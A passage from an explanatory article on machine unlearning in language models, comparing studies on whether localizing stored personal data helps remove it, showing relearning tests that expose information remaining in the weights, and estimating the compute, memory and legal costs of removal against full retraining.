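Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. To meet the standard, the weights after unlearning must be the same as they would have been if Varga's address had been ivarga@example.org, apart from chance variation between training runs. Changing only the second neuron does not meet it, because the first neuron still favours the real address.

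Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that nobody could guess. Varga's address fits this definition poorly because a model that had never seen it could guess it from her name and the conference's domain. Checking the definition directly would also require training many copies of a large model with different answers. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, in which they either inspect the weights or check whether the information comes back.

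### Planting personal data in known weights

To judge from the weights whether information has gone, researchers have to know where it was stored. If they used a localization method such as gradient attribution to find it, a good result would show only that two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this circularity in *LACUNA* by choosing where each piece of data would be stored before training the model on it.

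The researchers continued training two open models, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The new data combined 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text with 3.4 billion tokens of articles, forum posts, reviews, and questions with answers about invented people. The researchers divided 1,200 of these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough to be useful. At 5% both did, and their scores on general tests stayed close to those of the original models.

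The tests cover email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each kind of detail, Boglioni and colleagues selected 200 people whose details the model could reproduce. They tried to remove the details of 100 people and keep those of the other 100. The first 100 came from three of the six groups, so their data was in a known 15% of the eligible weights.

Localization precision is the probability that unlearning changed a randomly chosen weight from that 15% more than a randomly chosen weight from the rest. For example, if two weights from the 15% changed by 0.5 and 0.2, and two from the rest changed by 0.3 and 0.1, the weight from the 15% changed more in three of the four possible pairs, so the precision is 0.75. A score of 1.0 means that every weight in the 15% changed more than every other weight, and 0.5 means that the method did no better than chance. Boglioni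 and colleagues also tried scores based on the direction of the change and credited each method with its best result.

### What the methods changed

They tested SimNPO, which trains all the weights with a bounded forget loss; MemFlex, which trains only selected modules; and AlphaEdit, which calculates an edit that spares a retained sample. They also built OracleGrad, an oracle that has the list of the right weights and trains only those, using gradient ascent with a retain term. The table gives the results for email addresses. The second and third columns show the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicted correctly, and the fourth shows the change in its MMLU score in points.

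| Model and method | Forget set | Retain set | MMLU | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
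| 7B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

None of the three practical methods concentrated its changes on the right weights. In the 7B model, MemFlex and the oracle scored the same on the forget set, the retain set and MMLU, although MemFlex had a precision of 0.500 and the oracle 0.911. Nobody could tell from these output scores which method had changed the weights that held the addresses.

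Other measurements do distinguish the methods. The 7B model gave the correct retained answers an average probability of 99.9% after OracleGrad and almost zero after MemFlex. After MemFlex, the model still ranked the right tokens first but gave them very little probability. SimNPO scores well on both sets of addresses, but it lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail removed. The 1B model lost at most 3 points.

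AlphaEdit did worst, damaging the retain set about as much as it cleared the forget set in the 1B model. It could not separate data with a similar structure, and some of the other methods also had trouble when both sets contained the same kind of detail. Boglioni and colleagues therefore always put different kinds of detail in the two sets, for example forgetting licence numbers while keeping email addresses. An operator who wanted to remove Varga's address but keep her colleagues' addresses would face a harder task than any in the benchmark.

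The precision score underrates methods that change only a few weights. A method that changed 1% of the eligible weights, all of them correct, would score only about 0.53 on the size of its changes, because most pairs would be ties. Boglioni and colleagues checked for this by computing the scores only within the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit, and the scores did not improve.

The random layout is a more serious limitation. The right weights are scattered through every large matrix in about the same proportion, so a method that selects whole modules cannot find one that holds the data. MemFlex's score of 0.500 shows that it missed memories stored this way. It might do better with a memory stored in particular neurons or layers.

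Boglioni and colleagues write that training an ordinary model can change every weight, and that its memories may not be very localised. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data should confine what the model memorises to chosen weights or modules from the start. That would not help Varga, whose model is already trained.

### Relearning in LACUNA

The researchers then trained each unlearned model briefly on people who belonged to neither set, and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had a detail come back. Many email addresses returned after MemFlex and AlphaEdit, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues interpret this as evidence that precise changes erase information while imprecise ones only hide it.

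The results for numerical details weaken this interpretation. SimNPO, whose precision was barely above chance, resisted relearning as well as the oracle did, and in one test on the 7B model, relearning recovered no phone numbers after MemFlex. Part of SimNPO's resistance in that model may come from the general damage it caused, since a badly weakened model is less likely to recite anything. After every method, relearning also recovered much less from the 7B models than from the 1B models, and Boglioni and colleagues could not tell whether larger models are safer or whether the test was too weak for models of that size.

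SimNPO trains all the weights, while OracleGrad trains only selected weights and uses a different loss. The gap between their results therefore does not isolate the effect of finding the right weights. The cleanest comparison would keep the loss the same and change only the choice of weights.

### Edits that work in the wrong layer

Earlier experiments had cast doubt on whether an operator should edit a fact where it is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing results with the success of edits to 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work best on a fact in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect.

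Tracing did not predict how well an edit would succeed. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% in nearly every layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain, but the result also held for other editing methods and for erasing facts as well as replacing them. Across these variants, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation.

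Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit can succeed by suppressing the old fact while leaving it in the weights. When an operator uses AlphaEdit to install a refusal, then, a reliable refusal is not evidence that the edit has changed the weights that produced the old answer.

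### Right weights against wrong weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran the comparison that LACUNA lacks. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the TOFU authors that the models should remember. Next, they trained only a random 10% of the value vectors (the rows through which feed-forward neurons write their output) on the authors to be forgotten. This confined whatever the models learned about those authors to known rows. Finally, they unlearned those authors with the same loss, training either the known rows or a different random 10%.

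The researchers measured the balance between forgetting and retention with the area under a curve, so that a method could not look better by stopping at a favorable point. The table shows averages over five runs. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. DPO trains the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know".

| Forget loss | Llama, right rows | Llama, wrong rows | OLMo, right rows | OLMo, wrong rows |
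|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The right rows did better in four of the eight comparisons and the wrong rows in the other four, and no difference exceeded 0.007. Lee and colleagues also trained the model more directly, pushing the output of every feed-forward layer towards that of a model that had never seen the forget set. Training the wrong rows matched those outputs about as well as training the right ones.

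They conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work. That is convincing if "work" refers to the model's outputs. But whenever they trained the wrong rows, they froze the rows that had learned about the forgotten authors, so unlearning left those rows unchanged. By Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning had removed nothing from those models. The experiment is therefore also the clearest demonstration that a model can score well on outputs while its weights retain all the information.

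In a separate test, Lee and colleagues found that practical localization methods did no better than random selection. With NPO, training a random 10% of the rows gave a better balance in both models than training the 10% chosen by activation, MemFlex or WAGLE. They had to adapt MemFlex and WAGLE to select whole rows, which might have disadvantaged them. However, random selection was still slightly ahead when they ran WAGLE in its original form, on individual weights.

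### Finding the store and choosing where to train

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, distinguish where a fact is stored from which weights are best to train when unlearning it. They planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B through either its own weights or a low-rank adapter. A localization score identified the location very accurately, reaching 0.981 on the scale that LACUNA uses for precision. But when they unlearned 36 facts with NPO, training the adapter worked better for 35 of them. The storage location matched the better place to train for only 17.

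The figure of 17 out of 36 mostly reflects the fact that one option nearly always won, so it is weak evidence that storage and strategy are unrelated. The locator's test used 18 pairs of facts, which suggests that about half the facts were stored in each place. If so, training wherever a fact is stored would match the usual winner about half the time. The experiment shows that the best place to train is not always where a fact is stored, but it doesn't show how often the two would differ if neither option had such an advantage.

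Their tests on two benchmarks are more informative about ordinary localized unlearning. On questions derived from TOFU, a random choice of neurons ranked third among ten selection methods with both NPO and SimNPO, much as Lee and colleagues would predict. On LACUNA, the random choice ranked ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO. The better methods on LACUNA may have found neurons where training is more effective or does less harm. They probably didn't do better by finding more of the right weights, since LACUNA scatters each group's data evenly through the matrices.

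The ranking also changed with the loss. Projected Causal ranked first of the ten methods with NPO but eighth with SimNPO, while FILA rose from eighth to second. Qian and colleagues therefore choose neurons by the update's predicted effect, rewarding expected forgetting and penalizing expected damage. This did better on average than three strong alternatives on LACUNA with both NPO and SimNPO, but five older methods beat it when the loss was gradient difference. Qian and colleagues say their results show that localization is insufficient for choosing what to train, but not that it is uninformative.

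### How far the results conflict

LACUNA seems to support localization and the other three studies seem to undermine it, but much of the conflict comes from how they measured success. Hase, Lee and Qian and their colleagues measured what the models produced immediately after the change and how much else they lost. None of them tested whether brief further training brought the information back, and LACUNA's oracle had its clearest advantage on that test. An operator may be able to stop a model from producing information by changing weights in any of many places, but only changing the weights that store the information removes it from them.

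Boglioni and colleagues expect that better localization would make unlearning more durable, and *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) also presents localization as a route to robust removal, but Lee and colleagues doubt that a unique location always exists. LACUNA cannot settle this disagreement because its location is artificial, as are the planted rows in Lee's experiment. Applying a relearning test to the two versions of Lee's models would at least show whether changing the right weights protects against recovery when everything else is equal. For a fact that a model learned in ordinary training, the right weights may be impossible to identify or may number in the millions.

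### Inspecting vectors in ordinary models

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for stored knowledge that researchers had not planted. They projected value vectors into the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues had done, and selected those whose top tokens clearly belonged to one concept. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, lists hundreds of these concepts in two open models and the vectors that encode them. Researchers can then compare each vector before and after unlearning.

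Existing unlearning methods hardly changed the concept vectors. They mostly stopped the model from using those vectors, so the knowledge stayed in the weights even though the model didn't express it. When the vectors were ablated directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became less vulnerable to adversarial prompts, as one would expect if the vectors held some of that knowledge.

However, ConceptVectors covers only knowledge that is readable in this way. Most value vectors in the model that Geva and colleagues studied had no clear connection to the next word, and a person's address is unlikely to have its own vector. The benchmark also relies on a localization method to decide where the knowledge is, a circularity that LACUNA was designed to avoid. An unchanged concept vector is good evidence that something remains, but even if the vector has changed, other weights may still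 hold the knowledge.

### Training on some removed facts and checking others

Deeb and Roger's test can be run without knowing where the model stores the information. Unrelated facts that the model should forget are divided at random into two sets, T and V, and the operator unlearns both. A tester then trains the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. If the facts are independent, T contains nothing that helps with V, so any correct answers must come from information still in the weights. Training on T can expose this information because it may reverse a general tendency not to output the unlearned facts.

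The main measure compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same training:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V) / (original model's accuracy on V)

The study tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly in Llama 3 8B. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, answers to general-knowledge questions and hazardous technical knowledge, all of which the model had learned in its original training. When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

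Guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, so even a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scored 70%, that rate would be 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 62%, which is still a large recovery. The need to protect other knowledge does not explain the recovery either. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, the model still recovered the forgotten years.

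The results were different when the researchers fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people and then unlearned them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years got at most 31.2% right after the same training, so very little can have remained after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, results on TOFU and other benchmarks with invented people may overstate how well a method would remove information learned in the original training, such as Varga's address. LACUNA mixes its invented people with billions of tokens of ordinary text. This is closer to the original training, but the model still learns about these people late in training.

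Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew to be present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on birth years, then trained only the second half to unlearn some of those years, so the layers that had stored them did not change. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, then rose to 83% in the test. A low recovery rate still does not guarantee removal, because if a method hid each fact in a different way, training on some facts might not reveal the others.

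Other relearning tests also suggest that some of the information remains in the weights. Even with the more durable methods of Sondej and Yang and of Suslik and colleagues, accuracy after relearning was usually well above chance.

### When the tests mislead

A test that changes the model can also teach it something. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests add information in this way, making some reports of failed unlearning unreliable. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy rose on questions it had not seen. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known the answers beforehand, and the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. Each author has ten questions, and training on some could help the model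 answer the others, so the demonstration is most convincing if all ten were either used for training or held out.

They raise a similar objection to tests that place a specially optimised text before each question. One such text had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000, or 1,500 bits. Getting 55% of 1,300 four-option questions right takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits, so the text might in principle contain the answers itself. However, this calculation gives only the text's capacity. Its makers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could contain more than a thousand unrelated answers.

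A change of format can also reverse the conclusion. When Feng and colleagues asked an unlearned model for the letter of the correct option, the added text brought its accuracy on hazardous biology to 53.9%. When the model had to write the answer, accuracy was 26.3%. Some of this gap is unrelated to unlearning, because writing an answer is harder for any model. In another test, NPO made the model less likely to choose the correct letter but more likely to write the correct answer, so testing in either format alone would have been misleading.

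They recommend that evaluators limit and report how much new information a test could introduce, and that they test several answer formats. Both steps would improve the evidence, but the objections weaken some results more than others. Feng and colleagues cite one RMU model whose accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to its original 64.4%, after training on a few examples from the retain set. Those examples can hardly have taught it the answers. Deeb and Roger's control with unseen birth years also rules out most accidental teaching in their experiment. The same control is much harder for facts from a model's original training, because it needs a comparable model that never learned them.

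Varga's address would be difficult to test, because a model trained on her colleagues' addresses might construct hers without remembering it. A tester would need to give the same training to a model that had never seen the page and compare how often the two models produced her address. If the unlearned model produced it much more often, its weights would still hold something about her. If both produced it equally often, the result would be consistent with removal, though the test could have missed an address hidden in the unlearned model in some other way.

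## What removal costs and how the cost grows with model size

A relearning test with a control requires training two models, which adds to the computation needed to remove Varga's address. Many researchers consider removal too expensive for the largest models even without such checks. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call most existing methods "infeasible and expensive" for models like GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Ren and colleagues also name scalability and successive removal requests as obstacles to wider use.

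If a company offers a model only as a service, outsiders can't change its weights, however much they spend. For the company, removing one address takes a tiny fraction of the computing used for training, even in a model with 405 billion parameters. Memory, trial runs, checks and a steady flow of new requests are larger burdens.

### Counting the operations

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In a model with N parameters, processing one token takes about 2N FLOPs, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Passing the gradient back through the layers takes another 2N, and computing a gradient for every weight takes 2N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

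C_train ≈ 6ND

Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²² FLOPs. An A100, a common data-centre GPU, would need about 180,000 hours to do this at 40% of its top speed. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), a law review article on unlearning, cites 184,000 GPU-hours for the same model, which is close to the formula's estimate.

Gradient attribution runs the model forwards and backwards over a sentence of T tokens, once for each of m steps:

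C_attribution ≈ 6N · T · m · L

The number of layers, L, belongs in the formula only if the operator scores each layer separately. The factor of 6 is generous, since attribution needs gradients for the neurons' activations but not for the weights. Dividing this cost by the cost of training gives

C_attribution / C_train ≈ TmL / D

Attribution takes more compute on a larger model. As a fraction of training compute, however, it depends only on the sentence length, the number of steps, the number of layers and the amount of training text, because the parameter count N cancels out. Developers usually train larger models on far more text, so this fraction tends to fall as models grow.

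Causal tracing needs a forward run for each combination of token and layer, repeated for s samples of noise:

C_tracing ≈ 2N · T · (T · L) · s

Doubling the sentence length quadruples the computation. Zeroing every neuron in turn scales worst, because a larger model needs more runs and each run takes more computation.

### One address in a small and a large model

Suppose the sentence containing Varga's address has 25 tokens. Her model has 6.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and its developers trained it on 130 billion tokens. The larger example is Llama 3.1 405B, whose design Meta has published. It has 126 layers, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

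The figures in the table are for 20 attribution steps, ten noise samples for tracing, and 1 million tokens of forget and retain text per training run. The general knowledge test, MMLU, has about 14,000 questions and comes to roughly 10 million tokens with worked examples before each question. The times in brackets are for a single H100, a newer GPU, doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed.

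| Step | FLOPs | 6.7B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, layer by layer | 6N · T · m · L | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ (2 seconds) | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ (6 minutes) |
| Causal tracing | 2N · T · (T · L) · s | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ (7 seconds) | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ (27 minutes) |
| Zeroing every neuron in turn | 2N · T · neurons | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ (7 minutes) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ (94 hours) |
| One training run | 6N · 10⁶ | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ (1.7 minutes) | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ (1.7 hours) |
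| One general knowledge test | 2N · 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ (5.6 minutes) | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ (5.6 hours) |
| Training and testing with 20 different settings | 20 × the two rows above | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ (2.4 hours) | 2.1 × 10²⁰ (146 hours) |
| Relearning test with a control | 12N · 10⁶ | 8.0 × 10¹⁶ (3.4 minutes) | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ (3.4 hours) |
| Full retraining | 6ND | 5.2 × 10²¹ (3,600 hours) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (26 million hours) |

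Removing the address takes about 2.5 GPU-hours in the small model and 150 in the large one (405B), including attribution, 20 settings and a relearning test. Retraining would take roughly 1,500 times as many GPU-hours for the small model and 175,000 times as many for the large one. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, removal from the large model would cost about $450, and retraining it would cost about $79 million.

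Real jobs would run more slowly, because short sentences leave GPUs waiting for data. Even if removal took ten times as long, it would use less than a ten-thousandth of the GPU time needed to retrain the 405B model. Removing a broad subject such as virology would also take far more than a million tokens.

Freezing most of the weights reduces the computation in a training run by at most a third if the selected weights are spread through all the layers. The model still has to process every token and pass gradients back through every layer, so only the 2N for weight gradients shrinks.

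### What full retraining involves

A company that wants to retrain has to find every copy of the unwanted text. The survey *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this search among the main burdens of unlearning. The search is quick for an exact string like Varga's address. The 15.6 trillion tokens are about 60 terabytes of text, which a system reading 10 gigabytes a second could scan in under two hours.

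Hazardous knowledge has no fixed wording to search for, so finding it would mean running a classifier over the same text. Even a small classifier with 100 million parameters would take about 2,200 GPU-hours, roughly 15 times the 150 needed to remove the address. An operator who writes a forget set by hand can skip the search.

Restarting from a saved checkpoint can shorten retraining, but it saves little when the text to be removed occurs many times. If a passage occurs once, at a random point in training, restarting from just before it saves half the work on average. If Varga's address occurs 40 times at random points, the first copy appears on average after 1/41 of the training, so a restart saves only about 2%. Each checkpoint of the 405B model also takes up 810 gigabytes for the weights and several times as much for the training program's other data. Qiu and colleagues describe the overhead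 of maintaining many model copies as considerable.

Training separate models on separate shards avoids the problem of early copies only if all the copies are in the same shard. In the image experiments that Hutson and colleagues describe, retraining one shard still took eight GPUs several hours. A company would also have to record which shard each document went into.

Hutson and colleagues also say that guaranteed removal from a 70-billion-parameter model would take "petaflop-days" of computing (8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs each), costing tens of thousands of dollars. They cite research on convex models for this estimate, which makes it weak evidence about language models because convex models are much simpler. The estimate does not describe retraining, since retraining a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 73,000 petaflop-days.

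### Memory

Ordinary full fine-tuning needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and the two running averages that the usual optimizer keeps take 4 each. Running the model without training it takes 2 bytes per parameter. The table is based on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory and leaves out the activations, which need additional memory.

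| Use | Bytes per parameter | 6.7B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 2 | 13 GB (1 GPU) | 810 GB (11 GPUs) |
| Training 1% of the weights | 2.14 | 14 GB (1 GPU) | 867 GB (11 GPUs) |
| Training all the weights | 16 | 107 GB (2 GPUs) | 6,480 GB (81 GPUs) |

Restricting training to selected weights therefore saves far more memory than computation, if the software stores gradients only for those weights. Many programs instead compute the gradient for a whole matrix and then discard most of it. Losses such as NPO also compare the model with its original version, which takes another 2 bytes of memory per parameter if the operator keeps a second copy loaded.

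Measurements in *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) suggest that the rule gives a minimum. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, so full training should need about 12 gigabytes of memory under the rule. Five unlearning methods used between 27 and 36 gigabytes on each GPU. The extra memory presumably held activations and, for some methods, a second model.

The frozen part still has to be in memory, which limits the savings. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearning methods for models that process both images and text. Training only the vision part took 22 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 55 to 61 minutes for methods that trained the whole model. Memory use fell much less, from between 50 and 68 gigabytes to 49. The time saved is more than a third, so other differences between the methods probably contributed.

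Editing a 405B model takes eleven GPUs, which a company that already serves the model has. For a university group, memory may be a bigger obstacle than computation.

### Wide layers and null-space edits

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need a matrix that summarises the keys the model should keep. For a feed-forward layer with h neurons, this matrix has h² entries. Finding its eigenvectors, as AlphaEdit does, takes roughly 10h³ FLOPs, and the number of FLOPs needed to invert a matrix of the same size also scales with h³.

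Varga's model has 16,384 neurons per layer, so each matrix takes up 1.1 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 neurons per layer, and its matrices take up 11 gigabytes each. GPUs are inefficient at this kind of calculation. At 1 trillion operations a second, one layer would take 44 seconds in Varga's model and 25 minutes in Llama 3.1 405B.

The calculation grows with the cube of layer width. The large model's layers are 3.25 times as wide as the small model's, so the calculation takes 34 times as much computation, which is less than the 60-fold increase in parameters. Many of the extra parameters come from having four times as many layers, and these methods edit only a few layers.

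The operator also has to run ordinary text through the model to collect the keys. Inverting the matrix requires at least h independent keys, and so at least one token for each neuron in the layer. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) recommends ten times the theoretical minimum, which reduces this preparation for ROME and MEMIT from many hours to a few minutes. At ten times the minimum, the 405B model would need about 530,000 tokens and 18 minutes of GPU time. But the tests did not cover successive edits, and a small sample could suit AlphaEdit poorly, because AlphaEdit protects only what the sample represents.

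When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 10,000 facts in GPT-J, finding the new outputs took 6.5 hours, or 2.4 seconds per fact, and changing the weights took 0.9 hours. Inverting the matrix was the slowest part of changing the weights, but MEMIT does this once per layer for the whole batch, while it repeats the search for new outputs for every fact. If the search time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 405B model would need about 2.6 minutes per fact on hardware of the same speed, or 440 hours for all 10,000.

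### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, every expert has to be in memory, but each token passes through only a few of them. Memory therefore depends on the total number of parameters, while computing depends on the number that are active for each token:

memory ≈ 2 to 16 bytes × N_total

training cost ≈ 6 · N_active · D

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Loading it at 2 bytes per parameter takes 1.3 terabytes of memory, 66% more than Llama 3.1 405B. But attribution for Varga's sentence would take about 17 seconds of GPU time, compared with six minutes for Llama, because DeepSeek-V3 uses far fewer parameters per token and has half as many layers. Training all its weights would need at least 135 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

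Null-space edits also take less computation when experts are small. Each routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 has 2,048 neurons, so decomposing its key matrix takes about 1/17,600 as much work as decomposing one from Llama 3.1 405B. Decomposing the matrices of all 256 experts in a layer would still take only about 1/70 as much. However, the model routes each token to only 8 of the 256 experts, so the operator has to run 32 times as many tokens as each expert needs, and more for experts that the model seldom uses. Rephrasing a question might also change which experts process its tokens, so the operator would have to trace several versions of it.

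### Trial runs, checks and published runtimes

*Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* describes checking as less demanding than processing data and updating the weights, which is true when the check is a short list of prompts. In the worked example, however, one general knowledge test takes more than three times as much compute as one training run, although reusing the test's own worked examples between questions would reduce this. A relearning test with a control takes twice as much compute as a training run.

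Settings that work for one model may not suit another. When Meng and colleagues moved from GPT-J to GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, they edited different layers, reduced the number of search steps from 25 to 20 and more than halved the permitted size of the change. An operator who removes information from a new model would probably have to repeat much of the tuning.

Papers often report how long a single run takes, but a whole project can take far more GPU time. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026), one run for one target took 2 minutes with refusal training, 8 with gradient ascent, 15 with NPO and 37 with a method that trains on pairs of answers. The full set of runs took more than 500 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation. The experiments in *BLADE* (2026) took about 450 GPU-hours, including evaluation but not failed attempts or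 searches for good settings. Both projects compared many methods, so an operator who had already chosen one would need much less GPU time.

Adding a retain term also takes time. *Forgetting-MarI* reports that gradient ascent on GPT-2 Large took 0.32 seconds per batch alone and 0.45 seconds with a retain term. On a Llama model, with twice as many retain examples as forget examples, the time rose from 0.63 to 1.50 seconds.

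On some benchmarks, unlearning saves little or no compute compared with retraining. In *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), teaching Llama-2-7B the test data took about 20 minutes on one GPU, and unlearning part of it took about 20 minutes on two. Retraining without the forget set would have used less GPU time. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), the initial fine-tuning took 6 to 12 hours, and each unlearning run with its evaluation took 4 to 8. Unlearning saves a large amount of compute only when the model learned the information during pretraining.

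| Work | Model and task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Hard Can It Be?* | Llama-2-7B, one unlearning run | 2 H200 GPUs | about 20 minutes |
| *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* | various models, one run with evaluation | 2 RTX 6000 Ada GPUs | 4–8 hours |
| *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* | image-and-text models, vision part only | 4 RTX 4090 GPUs | 22 minutes per pass |
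| *Forgetting-MarI* | GPT-2 Large, five methods | 4 A100 GPUs | 0.32–0.57 seconds per batch |
| *BLADE* | all experiments on six benchmarks | 1 H100 GPU | about 450 hours |

These times are not directly comparable, because the tasks and hardware differ. Reported savings also depend on the baseline. Hutson and colleagues cite an experiment that removed Harry Potter text from a 7-billion-parameter model in about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 GPU-hours for the model's original training. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) introduces LOCUS, which locates and trains 1% of the weights on a single A100, and reports that it is about 34 times faster than "full-parameter retraining". That baseline is almost certainly a fine-tuning run, because even at 34 times the speed, repeating the original training of a 7-billion-parameter model like Llama-2-7B would take more than seven months on one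 GPU.

### When requests accumulate

Retraining can remove any number of people's details at once, whereas the 150 GPU-hours cover only one address. If the operator handles every request separately, retraining becomes cheaper after

R = C_train / C_request

requests. For Varga's model, R is about 1,500, and for Llama 3.1 405B it is about 175,000. A small model with many requests may therefore be worth retraining, while the largest models almost never reach that point.

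Removal can require a lot of compute long before then. Handling 1,000 requests a month separately would take 150,000 GPU-hours in the 405B model, enough to occupy about 210 GPUs full time. Handling them in one batch would take much less, because the operator could tune the settings once. Attribution for 1,000 addresses would take about 106 GPU-hours, and the 20 trial runs with their tests would take about 146 if the training text stayed the same length. Testing whether each address was gone would add to these totals, and larger batches tend to damage the model more.

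The work of removal grows with the number of versions of the model. Hutson and colleagues argue that companies should list every model derived from the original and repair or retrain each one that still holds the data. A company with 20 fine-tuned versions has to apply and check the removal in all of them. Grasshoff and colleagues add that companies in a supply chain usually know little about participants more than one step away, so a company may not know how many versions exist.

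Suppressing information while the model runs leaves its weights unchanged but adds computation to every answer. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) runs two small models alongside the large one, which increases computation by a fraction of about 2n/N, where n is the size of each small model and N is the size of the large one. For a 10-billion-parameter model with two 1-billion-parameter helpers, the increase is 20%. After about 15 million tokens, the added computation exceeds that of one training run on a million tokens. After about 1.3 billion tokens, it exceeds that of all 20 trial runs and their tests, and a popular service could still reach that number quickly.

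### How large the tested models are

The calculations for Llama 3.1 405B are extrapolations, because published tests of localized removal stop at much smaller models. Li, Sun and Weng used selective pruning to remove whole skills from models with up to 70 billion parameters. The test of RMU on hazardous knowledge included Mixtral-8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters, and MEMIT's developers edited facts in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The main tests on email addresses and other personal details used models with at most 8 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

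Liu and colleagues went further, experimenting on 100 models of up to 236 billion parameters. Their method uses a classifier to detect prompts about the unwanted subject, then adds noise to those prompts' token embeddings. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not localized.

The gap matters because a method that needs little compute may not work. Larger models tend to memorise more, and nobody has shown that the layers, penalties and numbers of neurons that suit an 8-billion-parameter model also suit one 50 times as large.

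### When the law treats retraining as disproportionate

The GDPR's article on erasure mentions cost only when discussing the duty to inform others about an erasure request. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a company that has made data public must take reasonable steps to inform others who use it, considering the available technology and the cost. A company that has shared data need not notify the recipients if that would take disproportionate effort. The duty to erase has no similar allowance, which helps explain why legal scholars disagree about whether a person can demand full retraining.

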